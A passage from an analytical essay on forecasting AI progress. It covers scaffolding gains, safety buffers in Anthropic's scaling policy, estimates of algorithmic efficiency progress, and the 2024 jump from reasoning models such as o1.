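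They then kept the June version of GPT-4 and improved the scaffold by changing the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files, handling images and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate setup, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. Success rose to 38 percent, again give or take 6 points.

That eight-point gain was not statistically significant, and the data are as compatible with no improvement as with a gain of about 16 points. OpenAI's post-training clearly made a big difference, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR took the smaller second gain as tentative evidence that agents are hard to improve dramatically once the developer has trained the model competently for such work.

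I would read the eight-point result more narrowly. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, without full access to the model. Its staff left several obvious techniques untried and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. The task set could also have exaggerated the differences, because METR included some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one of the tasks it tried. The result also comes from one team working on one model from 2023. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is much wider, so eight points is not a general limit.

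A more elaborate scaffold can reduce performance. METR ran two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, on the same GPT-4 model as its own simple scaffold, and both did noticeably worse. A forecaster therefore has to consider how well people apply a technique, as well as whether it exists.

### How much room should a safety test leave?

A developer may test a model for dangerous abilities, find none and release it, only for someone to build a better scaffold six months later. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures start before a model reaches the level of ability that causes concern. METR ran its experiment to estimate roughly how large this buffer should be.

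Anthropic built a margin into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks that it introduced in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. If the company tested too late, or with too little margin, a model could pass that level unnoticed. The early rules included a sixfold buffer, set aside 1 percent of compute for elicitation, and counted a model as passing a dangerous task if it succeeded just 10 percent of the time.

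Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for a new full assessment if, since the last one, effective compute had increased fourfold or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated. Effective compute combines extra compute with better efficiency, so tripling both makes a ninefold increase. Anthropic measured the elicitation work in calendar months because it had no metric for the effect of such work.

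At the tenfold yearly rate estimated by Lifland and colleagues, six months of improvements would amount to a factor of about 3, slightly less than the fourfold trigger. Their full range gives a factor of 2 to 6. By this estimate, the two triggers were similar in size, but Lifland and colleagues themselves distrusted it.

The 2025 rules also left out sudden gains. In a full assessment, Anthropic had to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The margin therefore covered only ordinary progress. This is understandable, since nobody knew how to estimate the size of a surprising advance, but such an advance would make a recent test worthless.

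Anthropic had already dropped some of its fixed numbers in October 2024. It originally allowed only three months of post-training improvements between assessments, but found that this pushed its teams to test often rather than well. It also dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1 percent rule because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to support a precise margin.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, no longer has the remaining triggers either, so it doesn't require retesting after a set increase in effective compute or a set number of months of elicitation. Anthropic instead commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining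 that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

Neither condition for a separate analysis mentions a new tool or scaffold for a model that is already public. If someone found a technique that suddenly made a released model far more capable, the policy would let Anthropic wait for the next regular report, although the company could act sooner.

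## Do these gains depend on compute after all?

Tools and scaffolds improve an existing model, while better training methods reduce the compute needed to build one. The record of progress in training methods is longer. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the training compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

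If a steady supply of new ideas produced that trend, a forecaster could extend it without looking at compute. But much of the trend may come from a couple of ideas that became more valuable as training runs grew. In that case, it would slow if the runs stopped growing.

### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. The largest candidate was the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models. It compares each piece of text directly with the pieces before it. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text in order and keeps a running summary. Developers have since changed many smaller parts of the Transformer.

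In a set of ablation experiments, the researchers trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) reduced it by 1.17. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in range reduced it by 1.87, and a modern optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) by 1.67. The schedules for how fast the model learns differed by less than 5 percent.

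Even these modest gains did not multiply. The product of the separate estimates, including the switch from the LSTM, is 21.7, but the modern Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM was only 7.9. When the researchers reverted four newer components together, the model lost a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate estimates gives 3.55. They compare testing an old component in a modern model to putting a Model T's engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

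Lifland and colleagues had to guess how much different techniques overlap. These results are measurements, but they come from tiny models and cover training methods rather than tools or scaffolds.

Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for improvements they couldn't test well: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, up to 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives about 76. The 22,000 is still about 290 times larger.

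### Why an advantage can grow

Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers trained models of different sizes. They put the lowest achievable loss at 1.9. To reach a loss 3.4 above that floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a loss 2.5 above it, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. If their curves are extended to the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the LSTM would need about 77 times as much.

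A little algebra shows why the gap widens. Let L be the loss above the floor. Suppose the old method reaches it with compute C and the new one with compute D:

old method: L = A × C^(−a)

new method: L = B × D^(−b)

Setting the two equal gives the compute the new method needs to match the old one, and from that the compute-equivalent gain:

D = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

gain = C / D = k × C^(1 − a/b), where k = (A/B)^(1/b)

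If a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the new method's loss falls faster and the gain grows with compute. If a/b = 0.8, for example, the gain grows as C^0.2, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.6. A method with a 3-fold gain at 10^18 operations would have a 30-fold gain at 10^23, even if no one improved the method.

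C here is the old method's compute. If the gain is measured against the new method's compute instead, the exponent is b/a − 1, or 0.25 in this example, so the gain grows slightly faster.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so a/b is about 0.72 and the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. On these curves, going from 3.4 to 2.5 above the floor takes about 98 times more compute with an LSTM and 27 times more with a Transformer, which accounts for the rise in the advantage from 7.9 to 29.

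Gains from an algorithmic change can also shrink as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, reports that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but helps less as compute increases, until it is best not to filter at all. A forecaster who tested filtering only on small models would wrongly expect it to improve large models, when it would make them worse.

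### Two changes and a long extrapolation

The second gain that depended on scale came from correcting a rule of thumb. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to use most of it for bigger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The older rule wastes more and more compute above 10^20 operations, but the two work about equally well at that scale, so the correction would have helped little with the training runs of 2017.

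Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. At that scale, they credit the Transformer with a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling with 3.7 and everything else with 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 10 counts as half of a factor of 100.

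The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and it rests on very small experiments. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, objected in an essay for Epoch AI that this work extrapolates by a factor of about 100,000. Over that range, small errors in the exponents become large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent either way, holding the loss at 10^16 operations to its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

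Gundlach and colleagues may also have tuned the LSTM less well than the Transformer. They found very little research on how LSTMs scale, whereas researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve, which would shrink the extrapolated gap. Several earlier studies found that changing a network's design barely affects the scaling exponent, although one on speech found the same difference between LSTMs and Transformers that they did. The direction of their result seems fairly believable to me, but the factor of 352 could easily be several times too high or too low.

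The analysis also makes progress look less smooth than the original trend did. A factor of 77 is about four years of progress at Ho and colleagues' average rate. That average includes the Transformer, so the jump would equal more years of progress at the slower rate without it. The steady gains that followed may have come partly from developers using the same invention with bigger budgets.

A rate of progress means little unless the forecaster states the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise unchanged. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2.

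### Gains that need no scale

Some improvements do work in small models. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, adding different techniques to the same basic design. In their measure of each technique's effect on training efficiency, a value below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

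| Technique | Classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three above together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

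The combined gain of 3.48 shows that people can make training more efficient without a large computer. But the gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is some evidence against the label "compute-independent". Two sizes are too few to tell whether it would keep falling. The compute-dependent techniques moved in the predicted direction, but neither produced a gain above 1, so the experiment did not show the large benefits they are supposed to have at scale.

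In these tests the gains came close to multiplying. For the smaller model, the three separate gains multiply to 3.65, and the measured combined gain was 3.48. The larger shortfall that Gundlach and colleagues found, 7.9 against 21.7, therefore doesn't apply to every set of improvements. How well improvements combine probably depends on which ones they are.

FlashAttention is another way to benefit without extra compute. It reorganises how a chip moves data during training and leaves the number of operations almost unchanged. Training the larger model took 320 minutes with it and 484 without. The compute-equivalent gain includes none of this saving, although the developer could use the time to train a better model.

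Better data is probably the most important source of gains at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions. With 10^19 operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied together, these would give a 44-fold gain, but the measured gain from both was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years.

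Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also argue that much of the work on model design shouldn't be judged by efficiency. Many changes kept huge training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, so their main benefit was to make more compute usable. These changes are therefore even harder to separate from compute than the Transformer's growing advantage.

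But scale can't explain everything. Ho points out in the Epoch AI essay that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also credits data with most past gains, but sees signs that new algorithms have begun to contribute more. His example is reinforcement learning, but even that started to work partly because better data had produced models good enough to earn some reward.

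### Three times a year, or sixty?

Estimates of the yearly rate now differ by more than a factor of 30, partly because they measure different things. Some include post-training, which Ho and colleagues (2024) left out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures only how quickly others can match an existing capability.

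| Estimate | Yearly factor | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | About 3 | Pre-training compute needed to predict text equally well, 2012–2023 |
| A later estimate by Ho and others, 2025 | 6, or 10 to 20 with other methods | Mostly pre-training, with some gains from post-training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | Training compute of the cheapest models to reach a given benchmark score |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Advantage over an LSTM as training budgets grow |
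| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Public recipes and data at a fixed, small budget |

The intervals are very wide. For the estimate of 6, the 95 percent intervals for different model families run from 2 to 50. With updated data, the interval for the estimate of 3 runs from 1.5 to 64.

MIRI picks a score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. It then finds the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to estimate how quickly the compute needed fell. It repeats this for other scores. The median slope is a 16-fold drop per year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold.

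With few models, such a line can give absurd results. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace lasted a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Developers may also train newer models more heavily for the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

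Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, nevertheless agrees that a factor of 3 is too low for catching up. MIRI expects a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. The best models won't necessarily improve as if they had 20 times the compute, because distillation can help a developer catch up only after someone has built the larger model.

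Parker Whitfill pointed out that Ho and colleagues' statistical fit treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms. If the developers with the best algorithms also train the biggest models, the fit overstates the contribution of compute. If they have little compute, it overstates the contribution of algorithms. Ho accepts that the true rate of algorithmic progress could be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated. His best guess for all of training is now a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

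### Does everyone mean the same thing by progress?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that even estimates that agree may have little in common. He compares Ho and colleagues' figure with a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about a factor of 4 a year, and with an estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls by a factor of 3 a year. The last estimate concerns inference compute, and he attributes most of that fall to small models learning from ever-better large ones.

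Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Following Gundlach and colleagues, he attributes much of the faster historical trend to using those same two changes with larger budgets. He accepts that better data matters a great deal, but doubts that it explains a trend measured by how well models predict a fixed body of text.

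He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some progress twice. Suppose a developer uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and drops to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get it back to 60 percent. An estimate that counts all the new chips as extra compute already includes this recovery, so adding it as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain would count it twice.

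As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold drop could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Because he chose these factors to multiply to 600, they show only that his account is possible.

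Commenters challenged several parts of this. One listed many techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. The same commenter argued that better engineering had contributed much less than Byrnes first claimed, because large training runs have used a fairly similar share of their chips' capacity for years. In response, Byrnes revised the essay and raised his estimate for learning algorithms to the current factor of 10. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covers only innovations up to 2023 and that some of the missing techniques are important.

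The same commenter saw evidence of better algorithms in Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched two later model families on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so data could explain the result just as well. Nobody outside DeepMind can easily determine whether the algorithms or the data made the difference.

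Another reply defended Ho and colleagues' method, arguing that they had many models of different sizes from after 2018, so if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, they should in principle have found no algorithmic progress. But compute and time are so closely correlated in the data that their effects are hard to separate. I think Byrnes is right that the threefold-a-year figure doesn't measure the arrival of new ideas. His own figure of 30 percent is no better supported, because it relies on one set of small experiments plus allowances for what they missed.

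Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports a view he associates with Christiano, that people quickly get close to the best efficiency an existing approach allows. If people were just as quick to perfect the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, it could arrive very suddenly.

### What it costs to find a method

Discovering a method that saves compute may itself take a lot of compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute used in the original papers behind 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. About half would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, since they do the same mathematics more efficiently and don't require a full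 training run to test.

Finding the Transformer took little compute. All the models in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations to train, on a single machine with eight chips. The Transformer's advantage over its rivals was already large enough at that scale to notice without a giant training run. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from the same paper that its gain was then between 20 and 50.

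More recent methods have taken more compute to develop. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations needed to develop one grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.86 to 3.38. Compute per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the increase. If the trend continued to 2028, a typical innovation of this kind would take 10^24 operations to develop.

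Barnett's totals understate the compute researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments, earlier research that the innovation built on, and most later tests at larger scale. The totals could still be higher than necessary, since researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to use it sparingly. They also cover only pre-training methods that developers published, so the compute needed to develop post-training methods and methods that companies keep secret could be quite different.

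In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson, who co-wrote Sanderson and colleagues' paper, puts more weight on the compute needed to check whether a method works at scale. He argues that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of past efficiency gains and look unpromising in small tests. Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 survey of post-training gains, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments now approach the size of the largest training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s.

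Both positions fit the history of the Transformer. Its inventors could see a large gain on eight chips, but they couldn't tell from those experiments how large it would become. A method that only catches up with existing ones at 10^24 operations would be much harder to find in small experiments, and the published record contains few examples of ideas that people abandoned for lack of compute. The same uncertainty affects forecasts of research by AI systems, because those systems may also need to run large experiments.

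### What can a forecaster hold fixed?

Forethought, a research organisation, used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to separate efficiency gains at a fixed compute budget from gains as budgets grew. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose by a factor of about 21,400 along the actual path of rising compute, but by a factor of only 155 with every training run held at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer. A forecaster who wants to know what new ideas would add if compute stopped growing should start from something like the 155-fold figure, then estimate how often advances like the Transformer occur.

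It's often reasonable to hold compute fixed when forecasting small improvements. If a technique leaves the scaling exponent unchanged in tests at several scales, its gain should carry over to somewhat larger models, and no forecast of future compute budgets is needed. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the same exponent without the combined post-2017 changes to the Transformer (0.089) as with them (0.093), though even that small difference could matter if compute grew by many factors of ten.

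The compute-equivalent gain of a scale-dependent method changes as compute budgets grow. A gain measured with one dataset, benchmark or set of other techniques may also differ with another. The list of methods may depend on compute too. Mixture-of-experts looks like a constant factor of 2 in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, but Forethought cites one estimate of 7 at 10^22 operations and another of 20 at 10^20, and both rise with further compute.

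This makes past progress a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing. Progress might slow, since much of the earlier gain came from larger training runs. But Forethought argues that today's larger budgets might have made new methods worthwhile, which researchers could still discover after the growth stopped. Progress at fixed compute could then be faster than the historical figure suggests.

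A scale-dependent method also becomes easier to find the longer people overlook it. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten the best LSTM by a huge margin. The jump would have been much larger than in 2017, but someone with today's budgets would probably have found the method before long.

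## Did anyone foresee the jump that reasoning models brought in 2024?

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. They did much better than earlier models at maths, science and programming, although OpenAI had probably not used much more compute to train them. Several people had already argued that language models would improve if they could think for longer, and one had published a rough guess at how much. None of them gave a date for the first reasoning models.

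### What OpenAI changed

Asking a model to reason step by step was an established technique by 2024. OpenAI's innovation was to train a model to do it well. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to make good use of its chain of thought. It reports that o1 placed among the top 500 American students on AIME, a qualifying exam for the country's Mathematical Olympiad.

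OpenAI has disclosed few details, but the general method is well known. The model gets a problem with a known answer and writes anywhere from a handful to several hundred attempts at it. As SemiAnalysis explains, a program scores each attempt, and training then makes high-scoring text more probable.

In the booking website example, the shop's tests could score the model's attempts. Attempts in which the model considers what happens when the clocks change in March would pass more often, so the model would gradually learn to check such cases. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning, but the model has to produce a huge amount of text during training, and it still gives long answers when people use it.

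The idea was fairly well known. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo as a "holy grail" for many AI laboratories.

The gains were uneven. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, found that o1 got only modest scores on them despite its huge improvement on AIME. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on many benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them. Reasoning models were barely better at guessing where a photo was taken or at writing fiction. Part of the reason is probably that a program can easily mark a maths answer but not a short story. That isn't the whole reason, since reasoning models also did better on a test of open-ended, creative answers.

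### Nine times the compute

Epoch AI estimated the new method's compute-equivalent gain from a curve fitted to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1-high, which is o1 set to reason at length. Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's models mostly fell between 1 and 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to training compute.

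These numbers are very rough. The curve is based on few models, some of which may have been trained on the test questions. It also attributes every improvement along the GPT series to more compute, though some came from better methods. This overstates the effect of compute, so the estimate for reasoning could be too low.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, without reasoning training and probably with more training compute than o1. It scores 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, one point above o1-mini and five below the full version of o1, which had come out two months earlier. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that a larger pre-training run produced a model about as capable as o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model.

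### Better training or just longer answers?

Some of this gain comes from longer answers rather than better training. Epoch AI tried to separate the two contributions using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. The researchers assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. They attributed the improvement with thinking switched off to training and the rest to longer answers, and found a roughly even split.

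But with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. So some of the gains that the even split attributes to training came from longer answers.

Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that most of the benefit of this training comes from letting models make productive use of longer chains of thought. To measure the split, he plotted the newer Claude's scores against the length of its answers and estimated what it would score if it wrote no more than the older one. He then compared that score with the older model's actual result:

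| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This comparison is fairer for anyone who pays for inference. But it depends on one pair of models, whose relationship is a guess, and on a straight trend line that can't continue as scores approach 100 percent.

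Reasoning training taught the newer model to use answers up to 30 times as long, so the table also doesn't show that telling the older model to write more would have produced most of the gain. With training and inference compute held fixed, the new method added only 4 to 9 points on these tests. Its larger effect was to make extra inference compute useful. People who tracked only pre-training compute would have missed this effect, as would people who tested new methods only on short answers.

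### Half a year ahead of the trend

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 130.0 in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 12 September, 0.23 years later, o1-mini had raised it to 136.6. The best score had previously risen by about 8.3 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so we can calculate the jump:

expected score = 130.0 + 8.3 × 0.23 ≈ 131.9

jump = (136.6 − 131.9) / 8.3 ≈ 0.57 years

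That is nearly seven months of progress at the earlier rate. The 90 percent interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133.0 to 138.0, which puts the jump between six weeks and nine months. The earlier rate is also uncertain, and the jump would be about four and a half months if that rate was 11 points a year instead of 8.3, or more than ten months if it was 6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is fixed at 130, so it adds no uncertainty.

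The full version of o1 followed in December with a score of 142.7, about a year ahead of the old trend.

### Did the faster pace begin before o1?

Epoch AI also estimated when the index began to rise faster. It fitted two connected straight lines to the index, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where they meet. The best fit put the change at 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 percent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before OpenAI released o1. In a later analysis, however, Epoch AI dated the faster pace, at 14 points a year, from September 2024.

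Much of the disagreement may come from how the researchers fitted the trend lines. The later analysis fits reasoning and non-reasoning models separately, which allows for a sudden jump. On 12 September 2024, its line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and its line for the others is at about 132.6. If we extend both lines backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before there were any reasoning models to plot. Forcing two lines to meet can therefore date the change too early, even if nothing changed until September.

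The index gives little evidence that the change began earlier, as some people suspect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits about a point below the non-reasoning line in June 2024, and its October update sits about a point above it, well within the margin of error. The model was unusually good at programming for one that didn't reason at length, though. Anthropic may already have been using reinforcement learning on code that a computer could check, and cleaner training data might also have helped.

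Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicted the next six months. It covered the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of maths tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

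Some smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well as separate lines did, so the data don't rule out a more gradual change. The data also can't separate the causes, because developers increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and the length of reasoning over the same few months. Nobody could have used separate lines to forecast the jump, because fitting a line to reasoning models requires results from those models.

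Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML's tasks differ from those developers were training for, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. But the researchers had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

The bend in the trend might also come from the tests. Many of the benchmarks that appeared around 2024 cover maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. If these tests separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply than the old tests did, the index can rise faster even if the real rate of progress hasn't changed. METR's measure could have the same problem. Its shortest tasks are single software actions, and models had mostly progressed to longer, multi-step tasks by the time its trend bent. The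 two measures would then share a flaw, and their agreement would be weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

This objection weakens the evidence for a faster pace more than the evidence for a jump. New benchmarks can stretch an index's scale, but o1 also did much better than GPT-4o on the same science questions, which new benchmarks can't explain. The size of the jump in index points could still be somewhat off.

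### Who had predicted it?

The basic trade-off between training and inference compute was documented by 2021. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones trained programs modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero to play Hex, a board game, on boards of different sizes. These programs can use extra compute during play to search through more possible moves. Jones found that a program trained with ten times more compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play. He measured this trade-off only in Hex and did not predict when language models would benefit from it.

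Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson extended the idea to language models in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023). They examined several existing techniques, including tree search and drawing many answers from the same model. When answers were hard to check, they estimated that about 30 times more inference could replace roughly ten times more training. When answers were easy to check, as in programming contests, up to a millionfold increase in inference could replace a thousandfold increase in training. They showed that the gain was available and roughly how large it could be, but didn't say when a developer would train a model to exploit it.

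The exchange rate from Hex is surprisingly close to Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning models, though that estimate is very uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used up to about 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor. In Hex, using 15 times more compute at answer time had about the same effect as 10 times more training compute, so a 30-fold increase should match about 18 times more training compute. Epoch AI's central estimate was about 10 times, but its estimates ranged from 1 to 100, so many other guesses would also have fitted. A forecaster in 2021 would also have needed to know that developers would make answers 30 times longer, which Jones's experiment could not have shown.

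Leopold Aschenbrenner came closest to describing o1. In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote about "unhobbling", or removing simple limitations that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He argued that models at the time could use only a few hundred tokens of thought effectively, like a person who has a few minutes for each problem. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to plan, notice mistakes and work for much longer.

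He also guessed the size of the jump. Citing the Hex result, he wrote that a 10,000-fold increase in the compute used for thinking might be worth a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute, very roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The first reasoning models had a much smaller increase, using perhaps 30 times more tokens. For that increase, his ratio would predict a gain equivalent to about 13 times more pre-training compute, again close to Epoch AI's estimate.

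Aschenbrenner's dates were much vaguer. He expected unhobbling and larger training runs to produce something like a remote worker by about 2027, but he didn't say when the first models would learn to reason at length. OpenAI released o1-preview three months after his forecast. He had worked there until that spring and may have drawn on what he saw, so it's hard to tell how well an outsider could have done.

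OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023. The release date depended on when a private project succeeded and when the company chose to publish it, and neither could be inferred from measurements of board games or a survey of techniques. None of these writers gave a probability that an event would happen by a given date, so nobody can score them like entrants in a forecasting tournament. They deserve credit for naming the mechanism in advance, and Aschenbrenner also for naming the training method.

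### Will the faster pace fade?

Progress was easier to extrapolate once reasoning models existed. Josh You's *How far can reasoning models scale* (Epoch AI, May 2025) argues that the early gains came during an unusual period. Reinforcement learning initially used very little compute, so developers could increase that amount tenfold without adding much to the total. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reasoning compute as o1 and released it only four months after o1. Such growth can't continue once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of total training compute, which was growing only about fourfold a year.

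Outsiders had to guess how close that point was, because OpenAI hadn't published its figures. The best comparison was DeepSeek-R1, an open model with scores similar to o1's. Its reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly 20 percent of the compute used to pre-train its base model. The largest training runs at other companies used more than 10²⁶ operations in total.

If o1 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1, then o3 used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and this would have to grow about 17-fold to match a total training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP. Growing tenfold every four months, it would catch up in about half a year, even with the total still growing. Josh You thought this might happen within a year and that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards. He added that developers could run short of suitable problems even sooner, but that better data and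 methods could also keep progress fast.

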